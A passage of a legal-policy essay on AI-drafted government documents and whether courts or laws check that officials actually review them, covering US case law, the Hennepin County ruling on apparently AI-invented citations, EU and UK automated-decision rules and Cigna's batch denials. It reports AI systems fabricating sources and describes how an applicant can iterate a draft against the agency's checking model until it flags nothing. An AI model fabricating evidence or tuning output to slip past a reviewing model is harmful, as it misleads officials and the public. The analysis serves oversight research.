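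Environmental review increasingly lacks such an opponent at the drafting stage. Martin and Perls note that all the earlier government-wide regulations required agencies to publish draft impact statements and answer public comments, but the 2025 template makes publishing a draft optional. The Department of the Interior must invite comments when it announces that it will prepare an impact statement, but it doesn't have to invite them on a draft. If it doesn't, the official may be the only person outside the applicant's team with a chance to find errors before approval.

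In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), a death-penalty case from Georgia, the state's lawyers had written the judge's order, and the prisoner objected that it recounted evidence from a witness who did not exist. The Supreme Court said it had never considered whether a judge may adopt findings whose text suggests the judge may not have read them. It sent the case back to the lower courts on other grounds and left that question open.

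Some AI drafts would contain that kind of internal evidence. If a signed assessment included remarks between AI agents, like those in the Idaho test chapter, a reader could reasonably infer that the signer had skipped at least that page. A plausible but wrong leak rate would be much weaker evidence that the signer hadn't read the page.

### Is an AI model like an applicant?

The rules for applicants' drafts make sense because applicants want approval, can be questioned by officials and opponents, and can suffer if they mislead the agency. How far these reasons apply to an AI draft depends mostly on who ran the model.

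| Who runs the model | Interest in the outcome | Who can answer questions | Who can suffer for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | The agency's own, such as meeting a deadline | Staff who chose the sources and instructions | The agency, if a court overturns its decision |
| A contractor hired by the agency | None, if its declaration is true | The contractor's experts | The contractor, through its contract and reputation, and the agency |
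| The applicant | A direct interest in approval | The applicant's experts | The applicant, if it certified something false, and the agency |

A language model gains nothing when an agency approves a power line, but an applicant can steer the model openly, by telling it to stress the benefits, or quietly, by giving it only the favourable studies. An applicant can also bias the assessment without writing anything biased, by generating many drafts and submitting the one it likes best. Suppose a model describes the loss of a wetland as "minor" in one draft out of ten. If the applicant generates 20 independent drafts, the chance that at least one will use that word is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent.

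Interior's rule would make the applicant hand over its studies, surveys and technical reports, but it is much less clear that 19 discarded drafts would count as any of these. An official who saw all 20 drafts would learn that most of them described the damage as more serious than the one the applicant submitted.

Using the agency's own model doesn't remove interest altogether either, because the agency may be reviewing its own project or running late. The model's developer might also have an interest, for example if it applied to build a data centre and the agency used its model to help evaluate the application. A contractor's declaration that it has no interest would not cover the company that made its software.

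An applicant's bias makes review easier in one way, because the official knows which way the errors are likely to lean. A reviewer of a mining company's draft can concentrate on claims that help the company, such as a low estimate of dust. Ordinary AI errors don't follow this pattern, and the boric acid controls that turned up in the Idaho chapter, for example, didn't benefit anyone. The reviewer of an applicant's AI draft therefore has to look for both kinds of error, including in passages where the applicant had no reason to mislead.

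In *Greene County*, opponents could cross-examine the applicant's witnesses. An engineer who estimated the noise from a substation can explain why the team took measurements in January and whether leaves on the trees would change the result. An AI system that drafted the assessment would not have taken the measurements, so its answers would not be evidence of the team's reasoning.

The table therefore lists people under "questions" even where AI wrote the text. Questioning them helps only if they know the subject. If an applicant presents an expert who studied the noise and then used AI to write up the study, the official loses little from the use of AI. If the expert first read the noise section the day before the meeting, the official would mostly learn that nobody had done the underlying thinking.

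An applicant commits a federal crime if it knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency. This law deters false statements best when drafters know whether what they write is true. An applicant that submits a survey result invented by an AI system, without checking it, may not know that the result is false. The applicant can still be liable if it deliberately avoided learning the truth, but prosecutors would find that harder to prove than an outright lie.

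Interior's certification narrows this gap. An applicant must certify that it used reliable data and prepared the analysis with professional integrity, which it could hardly do honestly if nobody had checked the AI draft. But the certification does not require the applicant to disclose its use of AI, so the official may not know to ask about it.

Congress attached the duty of independent evaluation to documents prepared by sponsors, and the Department of the Interior extends it to documents prepared by contractors. Staff who generate a draft with the department's own software are neither sponsors nor contractors. Oddly, an official could therefore have to verify and document the review of a paragraph that an applicant's model wrote, but have no such specific duty for an identical paragraph from the department's model. The general duties to use reliable data and reach a reasoned decision would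 still apply.

Examining an applicant's draft more closely than the agency's own made sense when agency employees exercised the agency's judgment as they wrote. It makes much less sense if they typed a request and received the text from an AI. An agency could fix this without new legislation by applying its procedures for outside work to its own AI drafts, though it would lose some of the time it had saved.

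### When one AI drafts and another reviews

An applicant may use AI to write a statement, and the agency may use AI to check it. The agency's AI could compare every figure in a long draft with its source, which the official in the solvent-plant example has no time to do. Catching the wrong leak rate would improve the review, and nothing in NEPA forbids using AI this way.

If an agency uses its own AI system to check an applicant's AI-drafted assessment, the value of the check depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose the draft contains 20 errors and the agency's system misses a fifth of them at random, so four remain. Now suppose instead that ten of the 20 come from misreadings that both systems share, because they use the same model or the same collection of old documents. If the agency's system misses nine of those ten and two of the other ten, 11 errors remain.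 The official would receive a similar-looking list of corrections in either case and could not tell from it how many errors remained.

An applicant with access to the model that the agency uses can weaken the agency's check without doing anything improper. It can run its draft through the model, correct whatever the model flags, and repeat until the model flags nothing. Many of the corrections will be real improvements, but the remaining errors will be ones the model tends to miss. A clean result will therefore give the official almost no information that the applicant did not already have. Checking the draft with a different model, or against source documents that the agency obtained itself, would help.

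The word "independently" in the 2023 statute was presumably meant to separate the agency from the sponsor. Two AI systems, one belonging to the applicant and the other to the agency, could satisfy that literally. But the duty to evaluate falls on the agency, and Interior's rule assigns it to a responsible official. When that official lacks expertise, the rule allows other bureaus and cooperating agencies to verify the analysis. An AI system is not a bureau or a cooperating agency, and it cannot take responsibility for what it overlooks. The better view is that an AI check can count as part of the agency's evaluation, much like a consultant's report, but a person must still evaluate the draft.

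In the solvent-plant example, the agency's system might flag 12 passages in 300 pages. The official could read all 12, ask the applicant to correct them and sign on the second afternoon. The official would then have evaluated the system's list but not the assessment, and would not have considered whether the plant should be beside the river at all. Because the system checked the figures, the official would have had time to visit the site, question the applicant's engineers and compare the proposed location with another one.

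## Will a court look behind the signature?

Suppose the official signs the solvent-plant assessment after reading only the 12 flagged passages, and a neighbour sues. The neighbour's lawyer suspects that nobody at the agency read the rest and wants to question the official about it under oath. A US court would almost certainly not allow it. The judge would read the assessment and the documents behind it, and decide whether the agency's reasons are sound. The assessment could therefore survive or fail in court regardless of how closely, if at all, an official had read it.

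The Supreme Court first ruled that an official must personally consider the evidence, and later made it very hard for anyone to find out whether the official had done so.

### The Morgan cases

In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, set maximum fees for the firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms sued, alleging that he had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence and had relied on what his staff told him. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote for the Supreme Court that "the one who decides must hear." The Court ruled that if the firms' allegation was true, they had not received the full hearing that the statute promised them.

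Hughes required the officer who made the decision to consider and appraise the evidence. A cabinet secretary did not have to sit through the testimony, since an examiner could take the evidence and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it. Hughes explained that courts give weight to an official's findings because they assume that the official has addressed the evidence and conscientiously drawn a conclusion from it.

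Lawyers then questioned Wallace, who testified that he had dipped into the bulky record from time to time to get its drift, and that he had read the briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. In 1938 the Court struck down his order because he had adopted findings that the government's own advocates had drafted, without letting the firms see and answer them, and not because he had read too little. In the same opinion, the Court said that judges should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the required hearing.

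The dispute returned to the Court in 1941, after the firms' lawyers had again questioned Wallace at length about how he studied the record and consulted his staff. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that Wallace should never have been questioned about this. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how carefully the judge read the file, and Frankfurter thought officials deserved the same respect.

The Court has never withdrawn the 1936 rule, so an official who decides a case like Wallace's still has to consider the evidence. But challengers have lost the most direct way to prove that the official didn't. The rule came from a case that involved a formal hearing with opposing sides. Most environmental reviews have no such hearing, so a court might require less of the official who signs the review.

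### Why an unread draft can pass unnoticed

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court explained when a judge may question an official. The Secretary of Transportation, John Volpe, had approved federal money for a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis. Congress allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and Volpe had made no written findings that there was none.

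The Court began with the presumption of regularity, under which judges assume officials did their duty properly unless a challenger shows otherwise. It added that the presumption does not protect a decision from "a thorough, probing, in-depth review". Its rule on questioning officials still applies. If the official made findings at the time of the decision, a challenger needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before asking how the official reached them. If there are no findings, testimony may be the only way to review the decision. The case went back to the trial court and then to Volpe, who in 1973 refused to approve the route.

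Volpe could be questioned because he had written nothing down. An agency with an AI system can always avoid this, because the system can produce findings on every required topic before the official signs. AI drafting therefore tends to remove one of the two grounds for questioning officials that *Overton Park* left.

The other exception, for bad faith or improper behaviour, is hard to use. The neighbour's best evidence might be a computer log showing that the official had the 300-page file open for 11 minutes. The agency holds that log and would not normally put it in the administrative record. To get it, the neighbour must first make a strong showing of improper behaviour, which is difficult without the log. Even with the log, a judge might find the 11-minute review careless but not in bad faith.

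Haste alone has not been enough to make a court look behind the signature. In *National Nutritional Foods Association v. FDA* (1974), the new head of the Food and Drug Administration signed final vitamin rules within two weeks of taking office. Opponents doubted that he could have considered the long record in that time, but the Second Circuit would not let them question him. He at least had inherited staff who had worked on the rules for years. If an AI system wrote the draft, the presumption could cover an official who spent as little time on it and had no such staff.

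The Supreme Court looked behind an official's stated reason in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he already wanted the question when his staff went looking for an agency to request it. The Court concluded that the reason was contrived and sent the decision back, because an official who must explain a decision must give genuine reasons for it.

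A close parallel would be an official who has already decided to approve the solvent plant for political reasons and then asks an AI system for environmental reasons. An official who signs reasons without reading them is a harder case because, although those reasons are not the official's own, the official is not hiding any others. A court could extend the 2019 ruling to cover this, but it would have to treat indifference as a kind of pretence.

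Challengers would also need documents like those that came out through litigation in the census case. Leaks can provide evidence too. An opponent of an AI-drafted transport rule would surely quote the general counsel's "good enough" remark, which ProPublica published. But the remark shows an attitude to quality and is weak evidence about whether anyone read a particular draft.

### What judges read instead

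Judges mostly examine the agency's written reasons. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had scrapped a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It argued that carmakers would mostly install detachable belts, and that many people would detach them. The Supreme Court overturned the decision. The agency could have required airbags if detachable belts might not work, but its explanation did not discuss that option at all.

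Under the opinion, a decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by a difference of view or by expertise. The agency must have given its reasons when it decided, and its lawyers can't supply better ones in court.

None of this requires the judge to know who wrote the explanation. An explanation that omits airbags fails whether the person responsible never considered them or considered them but wrote nothing down. In 1983, though, an explanation that covered every option was fairly good evidence that someone had considered every option. A language model that an agency asked to discuss the alternatives would almost certainly have produced a paragraph on airbags. If that paragraph gave plausible grounds for rejecting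 them, the challengers would have lost their best argument, even if no one at the agency had considered airbags.

Judges now read environmental reviews especially leniently. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway meant to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved it after preparing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court faulted the Board for saying too little about the effects of drilling more oil in the basin and refining it elsewhere.

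The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on how far an impact statement should reach and how much detail it should contain, and should not micromanage choices within a broad zone of reasonableness. To undo an approval because of a flaw in the statement, a judge needs some reason to think the agency might have refused the project if it had done the missing analysis.

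This means the solvent plant's neighbour could prove that several paragraphs on noise are wrong and still lose, because the judge may find that the agency would have granted the permit anyway. A false statement about drinking water would be a greater risk for the agency, because an official who knew the truth might have refused the permit. *Seven County* thus gives an agency good reason to check the facts its decision depends on, but much less legal reason to check everything else.

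### Has the agency earned deference?

Judges often justify deference by the agency's expertise. On that reasoning, an agency does not deserve deference for a judgment that none of its experts made. Hughes explained in 1936 that findings deserve weight because courts assume an officer has considered the evidence. If a language model concluded that the noise would be minor and no acoustics specialist looked at the question, that assumption is false. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court similarly held that an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rule gets deference only if it draws on the agency's expertise and reflects its "fair and considered judgment".

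A court could still reasonably defer. Congress gave the decision to the agency, not the court. A judge who refuses to defer on noise still has to decide whether the finding was reasonable, and probably knows less about noise than anyone else involved. Experts may also have influenced the draft without writing it, as when specialists prepared the inputs and instructions for the reactor application that Everstar's tool wrote. And if an agency loses deference by using AI, it has a reason to conceal that use, which the 1941 *Morgan* decision makes fairly easy.

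The case against deference is stronger for scientific judgments that the parties dispute. A judge who defers to expertise that nobody exercised leaves the question unreviewed. A court can address this without questioning agency officials, by asking the agency's lawyers to identify where in the record a qualified person dealt with the disputed point. If they produce a hydrologist's memo, for example, the agency gets the usual deference. If they have only the AI's draft, the judge can still uphold the decision when the draft's reasons are convincing, without crediting the agency with expertise it did not use.

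### Hennepin County and the missing studies

A dispute over sex education grants has come closest to testing these ideas on a text that AI may have written. The court applied the same arbitrary-and-capricious test, although the case did not involve a risk assessment.

Congress set aside $101 million for 2026 to prevent teenage pregnancy. About three-quarters of the grant money must go to copying programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest to developing and testing new ones (Hennepin County, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion*, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) signed five-year agreements with grantees in 2023. It tried to add conditions in 2025, but a court struck them down for lack of reasoning and evidence, and HHS did not appeal.

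In June 2026 HHS issued two new notices inviting applications. Applicants had to include abstinence education, align with priorities such as "ending support for gender ideology", and promote "body literacy". HHS defined body literacy as the ability to understand how the body functions when healthy, and claimed that girls who learn it are much more likely to remain abstinent. Three days after issuing the notices, HHS terminated nearly all the existing agreements, about three years into their five-year term.

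Hennepin County in Minnesota sued in July, together with King County in Washington, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education organisation. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up the seven articles that HHS had cited in support of body literacy. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) sets out what Talmor found:

| Articles cited | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| Two | Appeared to be entirely made up |
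| Three | Real authors, but the named journals had never published the articles |
| Two | Not challenged |

The middle three titles resembled those of articles the same researchers had published in other journals, but those articles didn't support HHS's claims either. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, and HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions. Another was a review of family planning methods based on tracking fertility, cited as evidence that body literacy promotes abstinence.

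Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026) says that HHS did not defend the citations. Much of HHS's *Defendants’ Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the court should not decide the case at all, for instance because disputes over terminated grants belong in another court and because Congress left such funding choices to the department. On the merits, HHS promised that a comprehensive review later would show that it had acted reasonably.

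Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that on 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper found HHS's changes "likely arbitrary and capricious". In an opinion that Education Week (2026) quotes, Cooper wrote that HHS was free to form its own views on teenage pregnancy but not to impose conditions that Congress did not intend. He also remarked that the department had cited studies that appeared not to exist or not to support its claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

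Cooper inferred AI use from the type of error. His remark does not identify a tool or a person who used one, and the county attacked the citations in its reply brief without mentioning AI. The inference is reasonable because language models are known for attaching real authors to articles they never wrote. A careless person copying from a bad bibliography could produce some of the same mistakes, though probably not five in seven. Techdirt's headline goes further than the ruling. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) stops HHS from implementing the new policy while the case continues and does not mention AI.

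The legal defect was the missing evidence. HHS would have been in the same position if an employee had invented the two articles without AI, whereas seven sound studies found by an AI system would have helped its case and given nobody grounds to object to the software. Better citations still might not have saved the policy, because most of the money was for methods with proven results and HHS's own notice had conceded a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". According to Common Dreams, Cooper also relied on unrebutted evidence that teaching abstinence alone generally fails to reduce teenage pregnancy.

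The grantees won only part of what they wanted. Cooper did not reinstate the terminated grants, because of doubts about the court's jurisdiction, K-12 Dive reported. HHS could appeal the order, but Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 16 September, contains no appeal. Most of the money was still unspent a few days before the fiscal year ended, according to NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026). In October the county's lawyers made a new complaint, alleging that HHS had awarded funds illegally, out of public view and with unusual haste, to a contractor with links to President Trump, according to Fitzgerald's *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* (2026).

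Talmor could expose the citations by looking up seven articles, without questioning an HHS official, and HHS had used those articles to support a central requirement of the policy. The neighbour of the solvent plant would have a harder time. An assessment with 400 factual claims might also contain five invented sources, but after *Seven County* the neighbour would have to connect them to something that could have changed the decision.

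This kind of evidence may also become scarcer. Before publishing a draft, an agency can run software to check that each cited article exists. That would improve the document, and HHS would have benefited from it. But it would also remove the clearest sign that nobody had read the sources, without making it any more likely that someone had.

### When the law asks for one person's judgment

Government purchasing has a stricter rule than environmental review. When an agency chooses between competing bids in a negotiated purchase, one official makes the final decision, which federal purchasing rules say must represent that official's "independent judgment". The official may use other people's reports but must document the reasons for any trade-off, such as paying more for a better design.

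In *Abdicated Judgment*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, considers how AI would affect this rule. She imagines an understaffed official whose AI assistant rates the bids and recommends a winner in a fifty-page report. The official finds no apparent errors and adopts the recommendation. When a losing bidder protests, the agency can show the tool's ratings but may be unable to explain why the winner's technical strengths were worth the extra money.

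Courts have long let officials adopt the work of human evaluators without repeating it. Tillipman replies that an official can question those evaluators, ask them to clarify a rating and send them back to reconsider. The vendor of an AI tool may refuse to reveal how the tool was built, and the licence may keep the agency from seeing its logs. The record then grows longer but contains "analysis no one can defend". During the lawsuit, the agency's lawyers may have to work out a justification for a choice that nobody inside the agency understood.

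Tillipman wants tools to give readable reasons, tie them to the published criteria and the contents of the bids, and let evaluators reject them. The ability to reject them matters most, because a language model will readily supply readable reasons tied to every criterion for whichever bidder it recommends. It could also draft the official's statement of independent judgment, and a judge who sees only the written record might find that statement more persuasive than one a tired official wrote alone.

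The rule still gives a challenger a way to attack the absence of personal judgment without asking what was in the official's mind, which environmental law often does not offer. Judges expect to see the official's own comparison of the bids, and have criticised officials who merely "parrot back" the evaluators' lists of strengths and weaknesses. Losing bidders also have a strong financial reason to look for this flaw, and they know their own bids well enough to notice when an evaluation describes them wrongly.

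*Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025) makes a related argument about environmental impact statements. Tuoya Saren, a doctoral candidate in law at Emory University, expects courts to be suspicious of an agency that cannot explain how an algorithm reached its conclusions or that did not check the quality of the training data. Saren argues that the less an agency can explain about the system, the more likely a judge is to find its decision arbitrary. Saren recommends combining AI systems that outsiders can audit with human oversight at the critical stages, ideally under a new statute. Saren also proposes that judges test the technical reliability of AI analysis as they test scientific testimony at trial.

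That argument works best when an AI system produces a prediction, such as how far solvent would travel if a tank leaked into the river. The prediction depends on assumptions inside the system, and a judge can fairly expect the agency to explain them, as with any other computer model. The argument works less well when the system only writes the text. If the draft argues that the plant is safe because the tanks stand above the highest recorded flood, a judge can check that against the flood records without knowing how the system was trained, so its opacity might never come up in court.

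Saren wrote after *Seven County* and acknowledges that the decision supports the opposite view. The article contrasts it with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves and stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear ones. This suggests that challengers could argue that a statute does not allow software to do a review that Congress assigned to an agency. A judge would decide that question of law independently, but would defer to the agency on whether it said enough about the river.

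The duty to evaluate a sponsor's draft independently is the obvious basis for such a challenge. A neighbour could argue that an official who read only what an AI system flagged had not done the evaluation the statute requires. The judge would owe the agency no deference on the meaning of "independently evaluate". The neighbour would still need to show what the official did, and would again face the presumption of regularity, unless the agency had described its AI check in the published document.

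### Prompts, model versions and rejected drafts

Much of this would be easier to litigate if the administrative record showed how an agency had used AI. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to review the "whole record", which judges generally take to mean everything the decision-makers considered, directly or through their staff. But agencies can usually leave out material that reveals their internal deliberations, including drafts, as the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019). This is meant to let staff speak frankly and to keep judges from probing how officials think, which is the concern behind the 1941 *Morgan* decision.

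Those rules were developed for people, and they fit some kinds of AI material better than others. The model's name, version and main settings don't reveal anyone's thoughts. They are more like the name of the air-pollution model an agency used, which any competent technical report should include. They can also matter a great deal, as the retrieval setting did in the Idaho reactor test. A judge asked whether the agency overlooked something would want to know which setting it used.

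The documents that an AI system searched are harder to classify. If a tool searches 120,000 old reviews and draws on 30 of them, and the official reads none, it is unclear whether the agency "considered" 120,000 documents, 30 or zero. Including all of them in the record would give the parties too much to read. Including the 30 seems right, because they contributed to the text that the agency adopted and an opponent could check whether they support it, but this is possible only if the tool keeps a list of them.

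The case for protection is strongest for prompts, because an official who types "explain why the noise is acceptable" reveals their thinking, much as in a note to a colleague. Yet the same prompt could be strong evidence that the official chose the conclusion before looking for reasons, as in the census case. A court following the existing rules would probably leave prompts out unless the challenger already had some sign of bad faith, so the neighbour would again need the evidence in order to get it. Agencies could avoid some of this trouble by publishing the standard instructions they use for every project, which don't reveal any one official's thinking.

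Rejected drafts look like ordinary deliberation, and an agency will say so. The usual reason for protecting them from disclosure is that staff would otherwise write less frankly, which is a weak reason when a language model wrote the drafts. A better reason, which does apply, is to protect the official's freedom to change course. But suppose the agency's model wrote ten drafts, nine of them described the loss of a wetland as serious, and the official adopted the tenth. If the agency treats the model's assessment as evidence about the wetland, the other nine drafts are evidence too, and they count against its explanation. The agency could instead say that none of the drafts is evidence about the wetland, but then it needs some other basis for its finding.

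None of this helps if the material no longer exists. Some AI services delete conversations automatically, and vendors update their models, so an agency may be unable to reproduce a draft a year later, when a lawsuit requires it to assemble the record. Tillipman's warning about commercial licences also applies, because an agency can't put logs in the record if its contract gives it no right to see them. It would have to negotiate that right before buying the tool.

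## What do laws requiring human involvement ask of the human?

A US court reviewing an agency's decision mostly examines the agency's reasons rather than the conduct of the official who signed them. Some other laws do regulate the reviewer. Most cover decisions about individuals, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job or a medical test, so they would rarely apply to an assessment of a chemical plant. They are still useful here as attempts to define when a person's involvement in a machine's decision counts.

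### A credit score that counted as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

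The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve every output and then saying that a human decided. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 tried to prevent this by requiring a reviewer who considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a related problem differently in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

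SCHUFA gives lenders a score that predicts how likely someone is to repay, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the case, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

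The Court ruled that producing the score could itself be the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer's score was too low, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases. The score therefore played "a determining role", even though the bank sent the refusal. The Court thought any narrower reading would leave a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would not count as having decided anything and so would owe OQ no explanation, while the lender could not explain a score whose workings it generally didn't know.

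The Court relied on how strongly the score determined the outcome and did not ask how carefully bank staff read each application. An outsider can study that influence by comparing scores with outcomes, without questioning officials about what they read.

### A signer who nearly always accepts

Suppose an AI system drafts assessments that each end in a recommendation, and an official adopts 98 out of 100. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the draft could be the real decision, and whoever ran the model would have to explain it. That reasoning fits best when the applicant ran the model, because the agency, much like the bank in SCHUFA, then formally decides but may be unable to explain why the draft calls the noise "minor". If the agency ran the model itself, the gap is smaller, because the agency both generated the text and has to answer for it.

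The acceptance rate still doesn't show whether the official caught every bad draft. An official who accepted 98 of the 100 drafts may have rejected the only two bad ones, or may have caught two bad drafts out of ten. Someone would have to recheck the accepted drafts to find out. The rate also leaves out anything the official did earlier, such as choosing the sources or sending a draft back for more work. A very high rate is a good reason to look into how an official reviews drafts, but it doesn't prove that the official fails to review them.

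Article 22 would not cover the solvent plant in any case. It protects individuals from automated decisions about them, and a company's permit to build beside a river is not a decision about an individual, even if the plant affects the neighbours' health. Article 22 might apply if an AI system used data about each household to decide who qualified for relocation payments. EU law thus gives a loan applicant more protection against automated decisions than it gives a factory's neighbours.

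### The AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design those the Act classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override the output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their own possible automation bias. The Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

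Article 26 separately requires organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Laux and Ruschemeier find this division awkward because the provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but the deployer controls many of its causes, including the reviewer's workload. For example, a provider could put a warning on the screen, and the deployer could still give the reviewer only two days to review 300 pages.

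Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias, and that providers should have to take effective steps to reduce it. That would make the law more useful, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still miss an incorrect leak rate in a draft assessment. But a provider could fairly reply that the text of the law mentions only awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that measures against the bias could go too far and teach reviewers to reject sound output.

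Enforcement would be hard too. A single bad approval rarely proves automation bias, because people miss errors for other reasons, and re-creating the reviewer's working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check the time stamps on a reviewer's decisions for signs of inattention.

There may also be no agreed right answer with which to compare the reviewer's decision. In one of their examples, a hiring tool selects three of ten female candidates and four of ten male ones. The women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80 percent, but the employer might still judge the process fair. An expert would face the same difficulty in deciding whether an official was wrong to accept "minor" as a description of noise.

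None of these duties applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

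Even then, the rules may not cover many tools that draft risk assessments. The Act's list of high-risk uses mostly concerns decisions about people, along with safety components of critical infrastructure, and software that writes an environmental assessment does not obviously belong on it. A provider can also decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task and does not profile people, and it could easily describe drafting for a human signer as preparatory. In SCHUFA, the Court refused to treat the score as merely preparatory because lenders relied on it so heavily. That approach is more realistic for a draft that the signer nearly always adopts.

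An organisation could also follow both articles of the AI Act and still break the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a well-trained reviewer who knows about automation bias may still base the decision almost entirely on the machine's output. Under SCHUFA, that decision could count as automated even if the reviewer had full power to decide otherwise.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

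The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling. Ministers may specify by regulation that particular cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

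The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposes a fuller test in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this test, the reviewer should have the discretion and authority to change the outcome, and enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. The reviewer should also consider the data behind the decision and act before the decision takes effect. The ICO expects this for every decision, so if an organisation checks only one in ten, the other nine are still automated. It also tells organisations to record how the person was involved.

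In the ICO's example of adequate involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. Designing the system would not count as involvement, because that happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person.

AI drafting doesn't fit neatly into this distinction. The expert who told an AI agent to describe the lights at Los Alamos was exercising judgment about that site before the draft existed, so the ICO's reason for excluding designers does not apply. Such early work should count towards a review, as it did in the Vermont road case, but someone must also check whether the finished draft followed the instructions.

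The 2025 Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would pass this test but fail the ICO's if an official could have objected but never opened the file. A signature line on an assessment likewise guarantees only that someone had such an opportunity.

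Failing the ordinary test also has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. The rules that took effect on 5 February 2026 replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation that makes a significant automated decision must tell the person affected, let them comment on the decision and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

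A lender that cannot properly review every application can admit that it has automated the decision and offer an appeal, which is better than pretending that a person reviewed each one. This approach would work badly for risk assessments, because an appeal can still get someone a loan a month late but does little for people living near a plant that is already leaking.

Organisations do not seem to have settled on what the test means in practice. In a draft impact assessment published in May, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

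### Cigna's batch denials

The best-known American example of nominal review comes from the health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna had built a system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. PxDx compared each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay. Claims that did not match went to the company's medical directors, who signed denials in batches. Cigna had adopted PxDx more than a decade earlier, and matching codes against a list does not require modern AI.

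Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a patient's deficiency. The patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had evidently considered something in the records, so even a real review can be poor. Cigna expected only 5 percent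 of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, so few bad denials would reach an outside reviewer.

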